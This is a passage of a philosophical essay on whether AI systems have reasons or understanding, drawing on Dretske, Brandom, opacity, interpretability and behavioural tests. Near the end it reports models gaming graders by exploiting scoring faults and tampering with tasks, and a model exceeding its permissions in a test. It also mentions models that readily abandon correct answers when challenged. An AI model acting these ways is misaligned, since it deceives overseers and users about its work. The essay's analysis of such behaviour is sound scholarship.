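Keshet replies that treating a system as if it had beliefs may be useful, but doesn't make the beliefs meaningful to the system. Fred Dretske has a similar complaint. The course notes *Robot Intentionality III* quote him as saying that to understand thought, we need a recipe for making it out of things that aren't already thoughts. One person's interpretation of another can't be an ingredient, any more than candy can be an ingredient in a recipe for candy. Dennett can answer that the pattern in the system's behaviour is there whether or not anybody interprets it. This seems right, but then we have to look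 for the pattern, and it isn't enough that somebody has taken the stance.

Dretske distinguishes two kinds of cause. When someone presses a doorbell, the press is the triggering cause of the ringing, because it makes the bell ring now. The structuring cause is the electrician's wiring, which explains why pressing the button rings a bell instead of opening the garage. Dretske thinks reasons explain behaviour as structuring causes. In the bird that learned to peck at red pellets, a visual state triggers each peck, but what that state indicates helps explain why the bird is wired to peck. On this view, a complete account of how today's peck happened still leaves something for reasons to explain.

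For the script that tests every change, the structuring cause is a programmer who thought testing was a good idea, so the reason is hers. A system that learned from the results of testing might have a reason of its own. Dretske's account, like Butlin's account of goals, makes a great deal depend on history. A bird that came into existence by chance, with exactly the same wiring as one that had learned to peck, wouldn't peck for a reason. Dretske could reply that its wiring really would be an accident. Still, someone who wants to know why the bird is pecking now may feel that he has answered a question about its past.

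Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom require an ability to justify what one says, which neither the bird nor the chess computer has. Brandom compares a child who says "That's red" with a parrot trained to make the same noise when it sees something red. Both respond reliably, as a thermometer responds to warmth. But the child knows that what is red is coloured and isn't green, and she can use "It's red" as a reason for thinking that the apple is ripe. She has also committed herself to a claim that others may ask her to defend, and she should take it back if she can't. Sellars called the setting in which people justify what they say the space of reasons. The parrot is outside it because it doesn't treat anything it says as a reason for or against anything else.

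A language model is better placed than the parrot, since it can write that red things are coloured and that a red traffic light is a reason to stop. It is harder to tell whether it commits itself to anything. In *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, an interview by Mölder (2025), the philosopher Emma Borg notes that such a system very often agrees at once when told that its answer is wrong. Someone who gives up a correct answer whenever anybody objects isn't defending it. But this is a fault of particular models, which developers may be able to correct.

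Brandom's standard is also demanding for people and animals. A toddler who hides a biscuit behind her back seems to have a reason, though she couldn't defend it in conversation. Anscombe discusses intention in animals, which can't answer the question "Why?" Brandom's standard may work better as a test for one important way of having reasons, in which other people can argue with those reasons.

### Parts and whole beings

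In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker warn against describing a part in terms that make sense only for the whole. They complain that neuroscientists write about brains that believe, decide and interpret. A woman couldn't decide to buy a coat without her brain, but her brain doesn't make the decision. Bennett and Hacker call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes.

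If they are right, a state inside the coding agent's network can't have a reason for running the tests, even if it helps to produce the command. But the lack of a reason in a part doesn't show that the whole, here the network together with the software around it, lacks one. Keshet is right that drawing a token involves no deliberation, but the same is true of a neuron firing.

Bennett and Hacker wouldn't accept that this gives the agent reasons. They follow Ludwig Wittgenstein in thinking that words such as "believes" apply only to human beings and to what behaves like them. A coding agent has no face, no body and hardly any behaviour besides typing. This objection seems less decisive than their point about parts. Someone who can only type may still have reasons for what she types, although we learned to recognise reasons in people who do much more.

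### Why the agent ran the tests

In the causal story, the agent's input contained the shop owner's request, the changed line and the developer's instructions. The network turned this input into scores using its weights, which training had set partly by rewarding repairs that worked. "Test" had the highest score, and the software drew it. Another program then ran the tests and added the results to the agent's input. In the reason story, the agent ran the tests because it wanted the repair to work and thought the tests might reveal a mistake.

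Anscombe would ask what happens when running the tests won't help check the repair. Suppose a message says that none of the tests have anything to do with sales tax. The script would run them anyway, but someone who was testing in order to check the repair would look for another way to check it, perhaps by working out the tax on a sample order.

On Dennett's view, an explanation that cites the agent's reasons has to predict more than the simple rule "it always tests before committing". The two predict different behaviour if the change only corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, or if running the tests would send real emails to customers. But the agent needn't weigh everything each time. Borg distinguishes acting from mere habit, without considering evidence, from using a rule of thumb, which involves considering a little evidence and may still be a rational way to decide. An agent that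 usually runs the tests but stops when it finds that they would send emails could be following a rule of thumb for a reason.

Davidson would require more than good results in all these cases. The agent would need something that amounts to wanting a working repair and something that amounts to believing that the tests bear on it, and the two together would have to cause the command in the right way. If an engineer could remove the belief but leave the word "tests" in the request, the agent should stop running the tests.

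Dretske would have to look at how the agent was trained. If testing became more likely because it had revealed mistakes the agent could then correct, the usefulness of the tests helps explain how the agent came to be wired to run them. But if developers had rewarded every test command, including commands that ran no tests, the agent would have learned to test because the developers liked seeing it test, which is their reason rather than the agent's.

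A follower of Brandom could ask why the agent is running the tests again when they passed yesterday. The agent should be able to answer that the code has changed since then, and stand by that answer if someone wrongly says yesterday's result is still valid. If the tests fail after it has reported that the repair works, it should withdraw the report.

It is difficult to say what would satisfy Keshet. An agent that consistently corrected its own false reports across conversations would behave as if it had commitments. He could still say that it was only simulating them, since he doesn't accept that the right behaviour or functional organization is enough. But he also allows that physical processes can realize genuine commitment, so he needs to explain which ones do.

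Even if the agent passed all these tests, its reason might concern only the program. It could run the software tests because it wanted the repair to work, without knowing why the shop owner wanted her customers to pay the right tax.

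## What the opacity of neural networks shows

The script that runs the tests before every commit is a few lines long, and any programmer can read it and see that it contains nothing like a reason. Nobody can read the coding agent's network of ten billion weights in that way, so we can't find out the same way whether the agent has reasons. Some people conclude that such a network can't have reasons, and others that it may have reasons that nobody can see.

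### Opaque to whom?

Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is opaque to someone if she doesn't know, at that time, everything about it that is relevant to what she wants to know or justify. It is essentially opaque to her if, given her nature, she could never know all of this. He thinks computer simulations are typically essentially opaque to human beings, because no person or group could follow so many calculations.

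In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif asks whether opacity is a property of AI systems or of the situation of people trying to understand them. Humphreys defines it as a relation between the system and the person. If an engineer spends a year studying the loan classifier and works out how it treats late payments, it becomes less opaque to her, but its weights stay the same and it presumably doesn't gain or lose any reasons.

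In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity. A bank may keep its classifier secret, an applicant may be unable to read code, and even an expert with full access may be unable to follow a calculation that combines thousands of numbers at once, because people don't reason that way. Only the third source is relevant here, since publishing the code or teaching the applicant to program wouldn't affect whether the classifier has reasons.

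Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three things that an expert may fail to see:

- the algorithm, or the general rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs
- how the code carries out that algorithm
- what happened in a particular run, on a particular machine with particular data

Someone can know one of these without the others. Cosmologists once ran the same model in two standard software packages and found coding errors that nobody had noticed, even though they knew what the code was supposed to compute. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data from a balloon-borne telescope, so even a correct program may give a wrong result in a particular run.

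An expert can trace how every neuron in a small neural network responds to a picture and still not know why the network classifies pictures as it does. Creel points out that engineers wrote the algorithm that trains the network but may not know the algorithm that the network learned.

### What the arguments leave out

People use opacity, or the lack of it, to argue for quite different conclusions:

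- Nobody can state the network's reasons, so it has none.
- Nobody can see what goes on inside the network, so it may well have reasons.
- We know every multiplication in the network, so there is nothing to understand.

All three need a further premise. Someone who says the network has no reasons because nobody can state them assumes that if something has a reason, somebody can state it. This isn't true of people. Suppose a man leaves his house to a schoolteacher he hasn't seen for forty years, and dies without telling anyone why. He probably had a reason, even though nobody can state it.

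We could weaken the premise to say that whoever has a reason must at some time be able to state it. This allows for the dead man, who could once state his reason, but it makes what engineers know irrelevant, because the premise concerns what the network itself can do. The weaker premise is also doubtful for toddlers and dogs, who may have reasons they can never state.

The argument that there is nothing to understand assumes that anyone who knows every step knows everything about the whole. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagines a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water and asks how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in the mountain of tape it would produce. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, accepts that a language model is "just statistics" but finds the phrase misleading, because we learn very little about any particular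 river from knowing that rivers are just water.

"There is nothing to understand" could also mean that nothing in the network understands anything. That claim depends on the premise behind the Chinese room argument, that following rules for manipulating symbols is never enough for understanding. Knowing every step of the network's computation doesn't support that premise.

A sceptic can consistently say both that nobody knows what the network is doing and that we know exactly what it is doing, because the first claim is about the learned algorithm and the second is about the individual multiplications. But if she draws the same conclusion from both claims, neither can give it much support.

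The fact that nobody can see inside a neural network doesn't support the claim that it may well have reasons. It means only that inspection hasn't ruled reasons out. Opacity would make reasons more likely only if it were more common in networks that have reasons than in networks that don't, and a network with ten billion weights would be opaque in either case. Someone who put the odds that such a network has reasons at one to nine before learning that it was opaque would therefore have no grounds to change them.

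Opacity would be slightly better evidence about an unknown machine. If experts opened a sealed box and couldn't understand the mechanism inside, we could at least rule out a thermostat or a pocket calculator. But we already know that a language model is more complex than those.

Two writers give opacity a larger role, though neither uses it to argue that networks have reasons. Vacura (2025), in *More than a tool*, starts from tools that people experience as parts of their bodies. A dentist feels the tooth at the end of her probe, and a crane operator attends to the load, not the levers. Vacura thinks neural networks are no longer like this, because they are partly autonomous, opaque and unpredictable, and so we have to rethink what an instrument is. He may be right about what it is like to use them, but unpredictability alone is not evidence that they have purposes of their own, since a roulette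 wheel is also unpredictable and nobody thinks it has one.

Schoeman (2024), in *Epistemic Opacity*, argues that we struggle to understand neural networks in much the way we struggle to understand brains, and that both become opaque because of how they process information. Opacity would be better evidence that a system has reasons if only brain-like systems were opaque, but climate models can be opaque too, and they don't have reasons for predicting rain. Creel describes how some of them became opaque in a different way. Over the years, programmers joined many smaller models together and added local fixes that had no basis in theory, until it was hard to say what algorithm the whole model was following.

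### A lender that anyone can check

Suppose a lender approves a loan whenever

2 × income − 3 × debt

is greater than 10, with both amounts in thousands of pounds. An applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 8 scores 40 − 24 = 16, so the lender approves her. If her debt were 10, she would score exactly 10 and the lender would refuse her. This is a perceptron, a very simple network that checks its weighted sum against a threshold.

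We can see the algorithm, the code and the run, and none of them contains an understanding of what lending is for. The lending program contains the numbers 2, 3 and 10. It would still give the applicant a score of 16 if the bank decided to lend only to flood victims or to stop lending altogether. A banker could explain why debt has a larger weight than income, but the formula doesn't contain her explanation.

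Now suppose a programmer spreads the same calculation over two layers. One neuron in the new layer adds income and debt, which gives 28, and another subtracts debt from income, which gives 12. The output neuron then computes −0.5 × 28 + 2.5 × 12 = 16. The scores will always agree with the original ones, because

−0.5 × (income + debt) + 2.5 × (income − debt) = 2 × income − 3 × debt

The numbers 28 and 12 are already less informative to a banker than 20 and 8. The programmer can continue this way for a hundred layers of thousands of neurons each, with some layers scrambling the numbers and later ones unscrambling them.

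An expert could still recover the 2 and the 3 by multiplying all the layers together. To make this harder, the programmer uses ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. She can get back any number *x* by computing ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*), so the scores stay the same, but an expert can no longer recover the 2 and the 3 just by multiplying the layers together.

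Someone who bought this network could discover the rule by testing it on a few hundred applicants, but would find it very hard to work out the rule from the weights. The programmer knows that the extra layers cancel out, so the network is much less opaque to her than to the buyer.

The extra layers haven't given the lender any understanding. We know this because they disguise two numbers and then recover them, and the network still can't respond to anything else about a loan. The matching scores alone wouldn't show this, since Block's example of a machine with every answer written down shows that two systems can give the same answers and differ in intelligence.

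Opaque networks may still understand some things. A trained language model couldn't write most of what it writes without its layers, and they are not there to disguise a simple rule. Whether the layers give it any understanding depends on what they do, and we don't learn that from how hard they are to read.

### Whether machines must be more transparent than people

Human beings are the standard example of things that have reasons, and their brains are extremely opaque. Crooked Timber (2026) calls it uncontroversial that many of our own brain processes are inaccessible to us, even when we can track their inputs and outputs. When a loan officer refuses an applicant because of his debts, nobody knows which of her neurons fired, but we don't doubt that she had a reason.

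Unlike the loan classifier, the officer can tell us why she refused, so someone might object that she isn't opaque in the way that matters. Her explanation could be wrong, since people sometimes sincerely give reasons they didn't act on. But she can give it without knowing anything about her neurons, so we can know a person's reasons while the mechanism stays opaque.

The comparison with people has also led to a dispute about what we should demand of machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument like this:

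1. Opaque AI decision makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. Therefore, this concern is a mistake.

Hill rejects the argument. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard. They think algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation.

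Whether premise 1 is true depends on what we want to find out. An engineer can rerun the loan classifier with one figure changed and inspect any number inside it. Nobody can return a loan officer to his state before a decision and change one neuron. But an applicant can ask the officer whether a guarantor would have made a difference, and will understand the answer.

Premise 2 seems weaker, because the need for transparency depends partly on how much damage an error can do. A careless officer harms the people who come to her desk, but a bank may use one classifier in every branch, so its errors can harm many more people. Errors may also have unexpected sources. Creel discusses the risk scores that some courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. These scores may rely on the number of earlier arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the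 same offence, the scores will be biased, and a defendant can't discover this by reading the code. He needs to know how the data were collected. It seems reasonable to demand this information even if the judge's own thinking is just as opaque.

Some of the demand for transparency may be less reasonable. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that we object to unexplained decisions from algorithms but accept them from judges, recruiters and doctors because we wrongly believe that we understand how people decide (reported in Young 2022).

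None of this settles whether a classifier has reasons. An applicant who asks why the bank refused him wants a consideration that justifies the refusal, and the bank may owe him one even if its classifier, like a screwdriver, has no reasons. But if premise 1 is true, anyone who denies that networks have reasons because they are opaque must also deny that people have reasons.

### Explanations inside a network

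Creel describes a program called LIME, which explains the output of an opaque system without looking inside it. Suppose a network has diagnosed a patient with flu. LIME gives the network many slightly altered versions of her record and finds a simple weighted sum that agrees with the network's answers for patients like her. Her doctor may learn that her temperature counted heavily towards the diagnosis. But LIME constructed the weighted sum, and nothing inside the network has to resemble it.

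Mechanistic interpretability research seeks a different kind of explanation, one that shows how the internal parts of a network produce its outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that trained networks already contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match what happens at each layer.

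For the two-layer lender, "2 × income − 3 × debt" is behaviourally faithful, but no step in it corresponds to 28 or 12. A more faithful explanation is that the network takes a sum and a difference, then combines them with weights of −0.5 and 2.5. A banker would probably prefer the shorter explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends partly on what a person already understands and what they want to use the explanation for.

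They are right that there is something to find, but that doesn't mean the network has the explanation the way a person does. A door lock contains pins of different lengths, and the right key raises each pin to the right height. A locksmith who takes the lock apart can explain why one key opens it and another doesn't. Everything she describes is in the lock, but she is the one who has the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call networks "proto-explainers" and write that the reason for a prediction lies in the network's internal mechanisms, which is a reason in the sense that a worn tip is the reason a screwdriver slipped.

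They could answer more convincingly that a network, unlike a lock, learns about the world. To predict where a pendulum will be, it may come to compute something equivalent to the pendulum's equation of motion, and so contain an explanation of the pendulum as well as of itself. But a clockwork model of the planets also embodies regularities in how they move, and it doesn't understand astronomy.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give conditions for an internal state to represent something. Roughly, the state must carry information about that thing, the network must use the information, and changing the state must be able to make the network respond to one case as if it were another. The original lender seems to meet all three. Its input for debt carries information about the applicant's debt, and the lender uses that information. If an engineer changes the input from 8 to 12, the score falls to 4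 and the lender refuses her as if she owed more. So by these conditions the lender represents her debt, but it still doesn't understand why a bank would care about debt.

Their account also limits what an extracted explanation can show about purposes. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that trace causes step by step, as opposed to explanations by purpose, such as that the heart is for pumping blood. An explanation of the classifier's refusals could therefore be complete by their standards without mentioning what loans are for. Researchers might find a representation of the bank's purpose among the causes of the network's output, but they could not assume that the network had one.

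Explanations extracted from a network may also miss something when the network is part of a larger system, because they cover only the network. Suppose the coding agent saves a note that the shop is closing tonight and reads it an hour later. An explanation of the network would show how the note affected the next command, but not how the software stored the note. If the whole agent has a reason, part of what gives it that reason may be outside the network.

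Researchers may not be able to extract everything even from the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider "alien concepts", which would affect what a network does but which no human could understand. They conjecture that humans can understand at least most of what matters in such systems, but they offer no argument for this. Gyges expects the opposite for very efficient networks, because if a network wastes nothing, the only correct explanation of what it does may be the entire network.

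A network that used alien concepts would be essentially opaque to us, but that wouldn't show that it has no reasons. A dog, for example, may turn left because of a scent that no human can smell or imagine.

To show that a network has the explanation researchers find in it, we would need to know what else the network can do with that explanation. The loan officer can use her reason for refusing a loan to answer a complaint. She can also see that the reason no longer applies once somebody pays off the applicant's debt, and that it doesn't apply to a grant, which nobody has to repay. The lender with the formula can deal with the paid-off debt if someone types in the new figure, but it would still refuse a grant.

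## Behavioural tests of understanding

The lending program that would refuse someone a grant because of her debts, even though a grant doesn't have to be repaid, fails a simple test of understanding. We can run this test without looking inside the program, by changing the case and seeing what it does.

### What someone who understands can do

Alison Hills lists the abilities that make up what she calls "cognitive control". Take the shop owner whose website overcharges her customers. On Hills's view, a programmer who understands why she wants the fault fixed can normally do six things:

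- follow someone else's explanation of why she wants it
- explain it in his own words
- infer that she will want the fault fixed from the information that it overcharges customers
- draw a similar conclusion from similar information, such as that she will object if the site charges for delivery when customers collect their orders
- give the right explanation when he hears that she wants the fault fixed
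- give the right explanation in a similar case, such as when she asks who ordered in March, the month the fault began

A language model might explain something well by repeating one of the many explanations in its training text, but this is less likely to work in unfamiliar cases. Chen and colleagues mention the philosopher James Woodward, who thinks that seeing how things are connected means being able to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" Suppose the site had charged too little tax. The owner would still want the fault fixed, because she would probably owe the difference to the tax office. If the fault affected only a test page that no customer could see, it could wait. A model that had merely learned to connect tax faults with angry customers would give the same answer in all three cases.

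A related ability is noticing when a rule defeats its own purpose. A library fines people for late books so that they bring them back. One borrower owes £60, which she can't afford, so she keeps the book and stays away. A librarian who understands what fines are for can see that this one is keeping the book out of the library, and may offer to cancel it if she returns the book. The library's computer adds another 20 pence every day. To test a machine for this ability, we would also need cases with an unusual detail that makes no difference, such as a borrower who has just changed her name. Otherwise a machine could pass by cancelling the fine whenever anything was unusual.

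On ability-based accounts, as Chen and colleagues call them, understanding consists in having such abilities, while on model-based accounts the abilities are only evidence of the right internal states. But having the right states doesn't seem to be enough, because we would hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if her brain encoded it but she usually misapplied it. A difficulty for ability-based accounts is that any test has a limited number of questions, while an ability covers cases that nobody has asked about.

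On either kind of account, a tester should choose cases unlike the ones in training. Chen and colleagues add that even the best models overfit to popular tests, which means they do well on those tests but worse on slightly different questions.

### Defining a concept and using it

Short exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to reveal the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that models may misunderstand things in ways that no person does, so an exam that works for people could miss a model's misunderstandings.

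They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that assigns 1 to every valid example or definition and 0 to every invalid one. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that only people with the correct interpretation answer correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its *f* still differs from *f*\* somewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

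In their main experiment, the keystone was a correct definition. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to say whether examples fitted the concept, produce an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. Many of the examples were new. Economics students wrote the ones for game theory, and some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training data ended.

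The models got 40 per cent of the producing and editing tasks wrong. For classification, the published failure rate is 0.55, on a scale where 1 means doing no better than chance. Since guessing gets half the answers right, the models misclassified just over a quarter of the examples. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, said that it didn't rhyme.

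Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models gave consistent answers. They asked each model for either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether its answer was an example. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were inconsistent about 30 per cent of the time, while o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, was inconsistent less than 2 per cent of the time.

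In a further test, models wrote and answered their own questions and then marked the answers. One model correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers were third cousins, then marked this answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that every such disagreement reveals a misunderstanding, because either the answer or the mark must be wrong. But when a pupil makes a slip and then corrects it, we usually take the correction as a sign of understanding. Their definition also doesn't allow for slips, since a single wrong answer makes *f* differ from *f*\*.

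Another weakness is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to people. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one. They partly anticipated this objection by adding correctly classified examples to the keystone, which improved the models' later performance only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if a model answered all ten further questions correctly, and a model that was right 90 per cent of the time would do that only about one time in three (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

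The seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for 2026 models. The experiment is still a good reason not to rely on definitions alone. The shop owner's coding agent may write a sensible paragraph about overcharged customers, but these models also gave good definitions of concepts they couldn't use reliably.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that it moved in an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

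*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. Someone who knew only Kepler's ellipses could say where Mars will be next year, but not what would happen if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. (A planet on a circular orbit would just escape.)

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that could predict orbits as well as Kepler had also found something like Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions for new solar systems had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

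They then trained the network a little further, on a small sample of the true forces, to predict the force on a planet. This should be easy for a system that already uses forces to predict positions, but the network did badly. Vafa and colleagues also used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance.

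A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so nobody could work out the force from the orbit alone. To make the test fairer, Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from each test system in the extra training. For our solar system, they scaled the forces so that they did not depend on the planet's mass, and the network still did badly. A comparison program recovered Newton's law from all five samples, but it had the advantage of receiving the masses directly.

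They also gave a smaller test to three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 times, together with the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" and didn't say what they were. In the published example, the outcome at position (−26.06, −7.01) is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵. The sun is at (0, 0), so the squared distance is 26.06² + 7.01² ≈ 728. At the planet's last position, (−20.28, −15.66), it is about 657. Someone who guessed that the outcome was a gravitational force would therefore predict

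2.91 × 10⁻⁵ × 728 / 657 ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵

Most of the models' predictions were poor, although any of the three could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked. Even if they failed only because they didn't recognise the outcomes as forces, that would be a gap in their understanding, because understanding a law includes recognising where it applies.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the first network failed because of how its designers set it up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random list of numbers, so the network had to learn which bins were close together, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions a network could use.

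A network that could use 100 positions encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less precisely. With only two positions it was the other way round. We can see why from a standard approximation:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that receives the current and previous positions already has every term on the right-hand side except the acceleration, which depends on the force. So the simplest way to improve its predictions is to compute the force.

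The network with the longer memory predicted orbits more accurately, although the one with the shorter memory encoded Newton's force better. Similarly, LOOK-UP scored higher than EQUATION. Liu and colleagues showed that a researcher can read the force off their network's internal states. They haven't shown that the network would pass the original test, in which Vafa and colleagues checked whether a network could use what it had learned for a new task.

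### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play it. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent often missed it and ran to the end of the level.

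By the designers' standard, this was a mistake. But in training, going to the coin and going to the end of the level had always earned the same reward, and the agent had no other way to learn which one the designers wanted. A child told to "get the coin" would have known, and a language model might have too.

More varied training largely prevents the mistake, and two agents that avoided it this way did not need to know why anyone wanted the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), another agent kept learning, without rewards, in levels where the coin had moved, and it correctly pursued the coin.

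### Knowing a purpose and sharing it

Some language models seem to know what people want but do something else. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives them programming and research tasks and scores the results automatically. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring program or tampering with the task. When asked, the models disavowed such methods and showed they knew users didn't want them. METR therefore thinks the models understood what users wanted but didn't share those goals.

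Someone can know a purpose without sharing it. A pupil who copies her homework may know that her teacher wants her to practise long division. People can also share a purpose without realising it. Someone may water the plants on the landing because she likes them, unaware that her absent neighbour hopes somebody will. So we cannot tell whether a machine knows our purpose just from whether it serves that purpose.

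METR may be right about these models, but there is another explanation. The models in the potemkin experiment could define concepts that they then failed to apply. Similarly, a model might be able to say, when asked, what the user wants, but not use this while it is working. That would be a gap in its understanding, and it wouldn't follow that the model had a different goal.

We could try to distinguish these explanations by reminding the model of the user's purpose just before it finds the fault in the scoring program. If it then stopped cheating, it had probably failed to apply what it knew, but if it carried on, it would look more like the pupil. We would also want to know whether it can tell cheating from legitimate shortcuts in unfamiliar tasks, since it might disavow cheating only because people usually do. Even if it can, its answer afterwards might not describe what caused its behaviour.

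A newer result is hard to interpret for the same reason. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as one sign that Astra understands users' intentions better. That may be true, but the evidence comes from the company's own test of its own product, and the result would look the same if both models understood the limits equally well and only Astra had learned to keep to them.

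### Working out a goal that nobody has stated

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of short turn-based games without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people can solve all the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, gives Astra two scores, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

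The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes down. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can continue them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in this second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort.

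Other models' scores depend on the harness too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its scores. Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, claims a score of 99.95 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with the Strands harness, against 30.16 per cent without it.

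Which score we should use depends on what we want to know. Someone who forgets everything between moves of a new board game, except what she has written on a card, may play badly even if she is able to understand the game. Astra's lower score may likewise reflect what it forgot rather than what it couldn't work out. But the standard harness is the better test of how well a model decides what is worth writing down. It is also better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same harness.

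The high score seems to be good evidence that Astra, together with a memory, can discover an unstated goal. A system that tried random moves until something worked would need far more moves than a person. With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. In a separate setup that allowed it to write programs, it built a model of a maze with moving guards and checked the model's predictions against what happened, which is close to answering "what if" questions about the maze.

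ARC Prize stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite endings. A level ends when the player reaches the winning position, so she can tell that she has found the goal. The coding agent gets no such signal when it has understood the shop owner's purpose. Its tests may pass although the site still charges the wrong tax, and nothing in the program will change when the agent works out that the owner is worried about refunds. A player can also discover how to win a game without knowing why anybody wants her to play it. The purpose here was to compare AI models with people, and no move depends on knowing that.

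### What behaviour can't settle

Suppose a coding agent did well on all the tests described here. It used the concepts it could define, answered "what if" questions about the tax, noticed when a rule defeated its own purpose, and worked out what the owner wanted without being told. It would be unreasonable to go on treating it like a calculator, but we still couldn't be sure how it had found its answers. Ned Block's machine would pass any test short enough for its stored replies to cover, and a real agent might likewise look up stored answers to the questions testers usually ask.

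Some philosophers think understanding also depends on a system's history or experience, and behaviour would be poor evidence of either. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has got to know a patient called Alex through many conversations. Conversations with a different Alex, whom it has never met, would have left it in the same state. If we think it understands only the first Alex, our reason can't be anything it would say or do now. They also mention a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that the girl hasn't been in love yet, however well she can define the word.

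These requirements seem less important for understanding why someone wants an overcharge corrected. An accountant can understand that without ever having met the customers or paid too much tax herself. A more serious problem is that, as long as the owner checks the results, an agent that wants the customers to pay the right tax will make the same repairs as one that wants to please the owner. To tell them apart, we would have to find a case where the owner would be pleased with a wrong repair. Langosco and colleagues could move the coin because they knew it had always been at the end of the level in training. A coding agent learns from a vast number of examples, and nobody has a complete list of the things that always went together in them.

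## Evidence from inside neural networks

Suppose one coding agent wants the customers to pay the right tax and another wants to please the owner. We could try to tell them apart by comparing the internal states that produce their repairs. The hard part is finding out which numbers inside the agents matter and what, if anything, those numbers stand for.

### Finding a state and testing whether the network uses it

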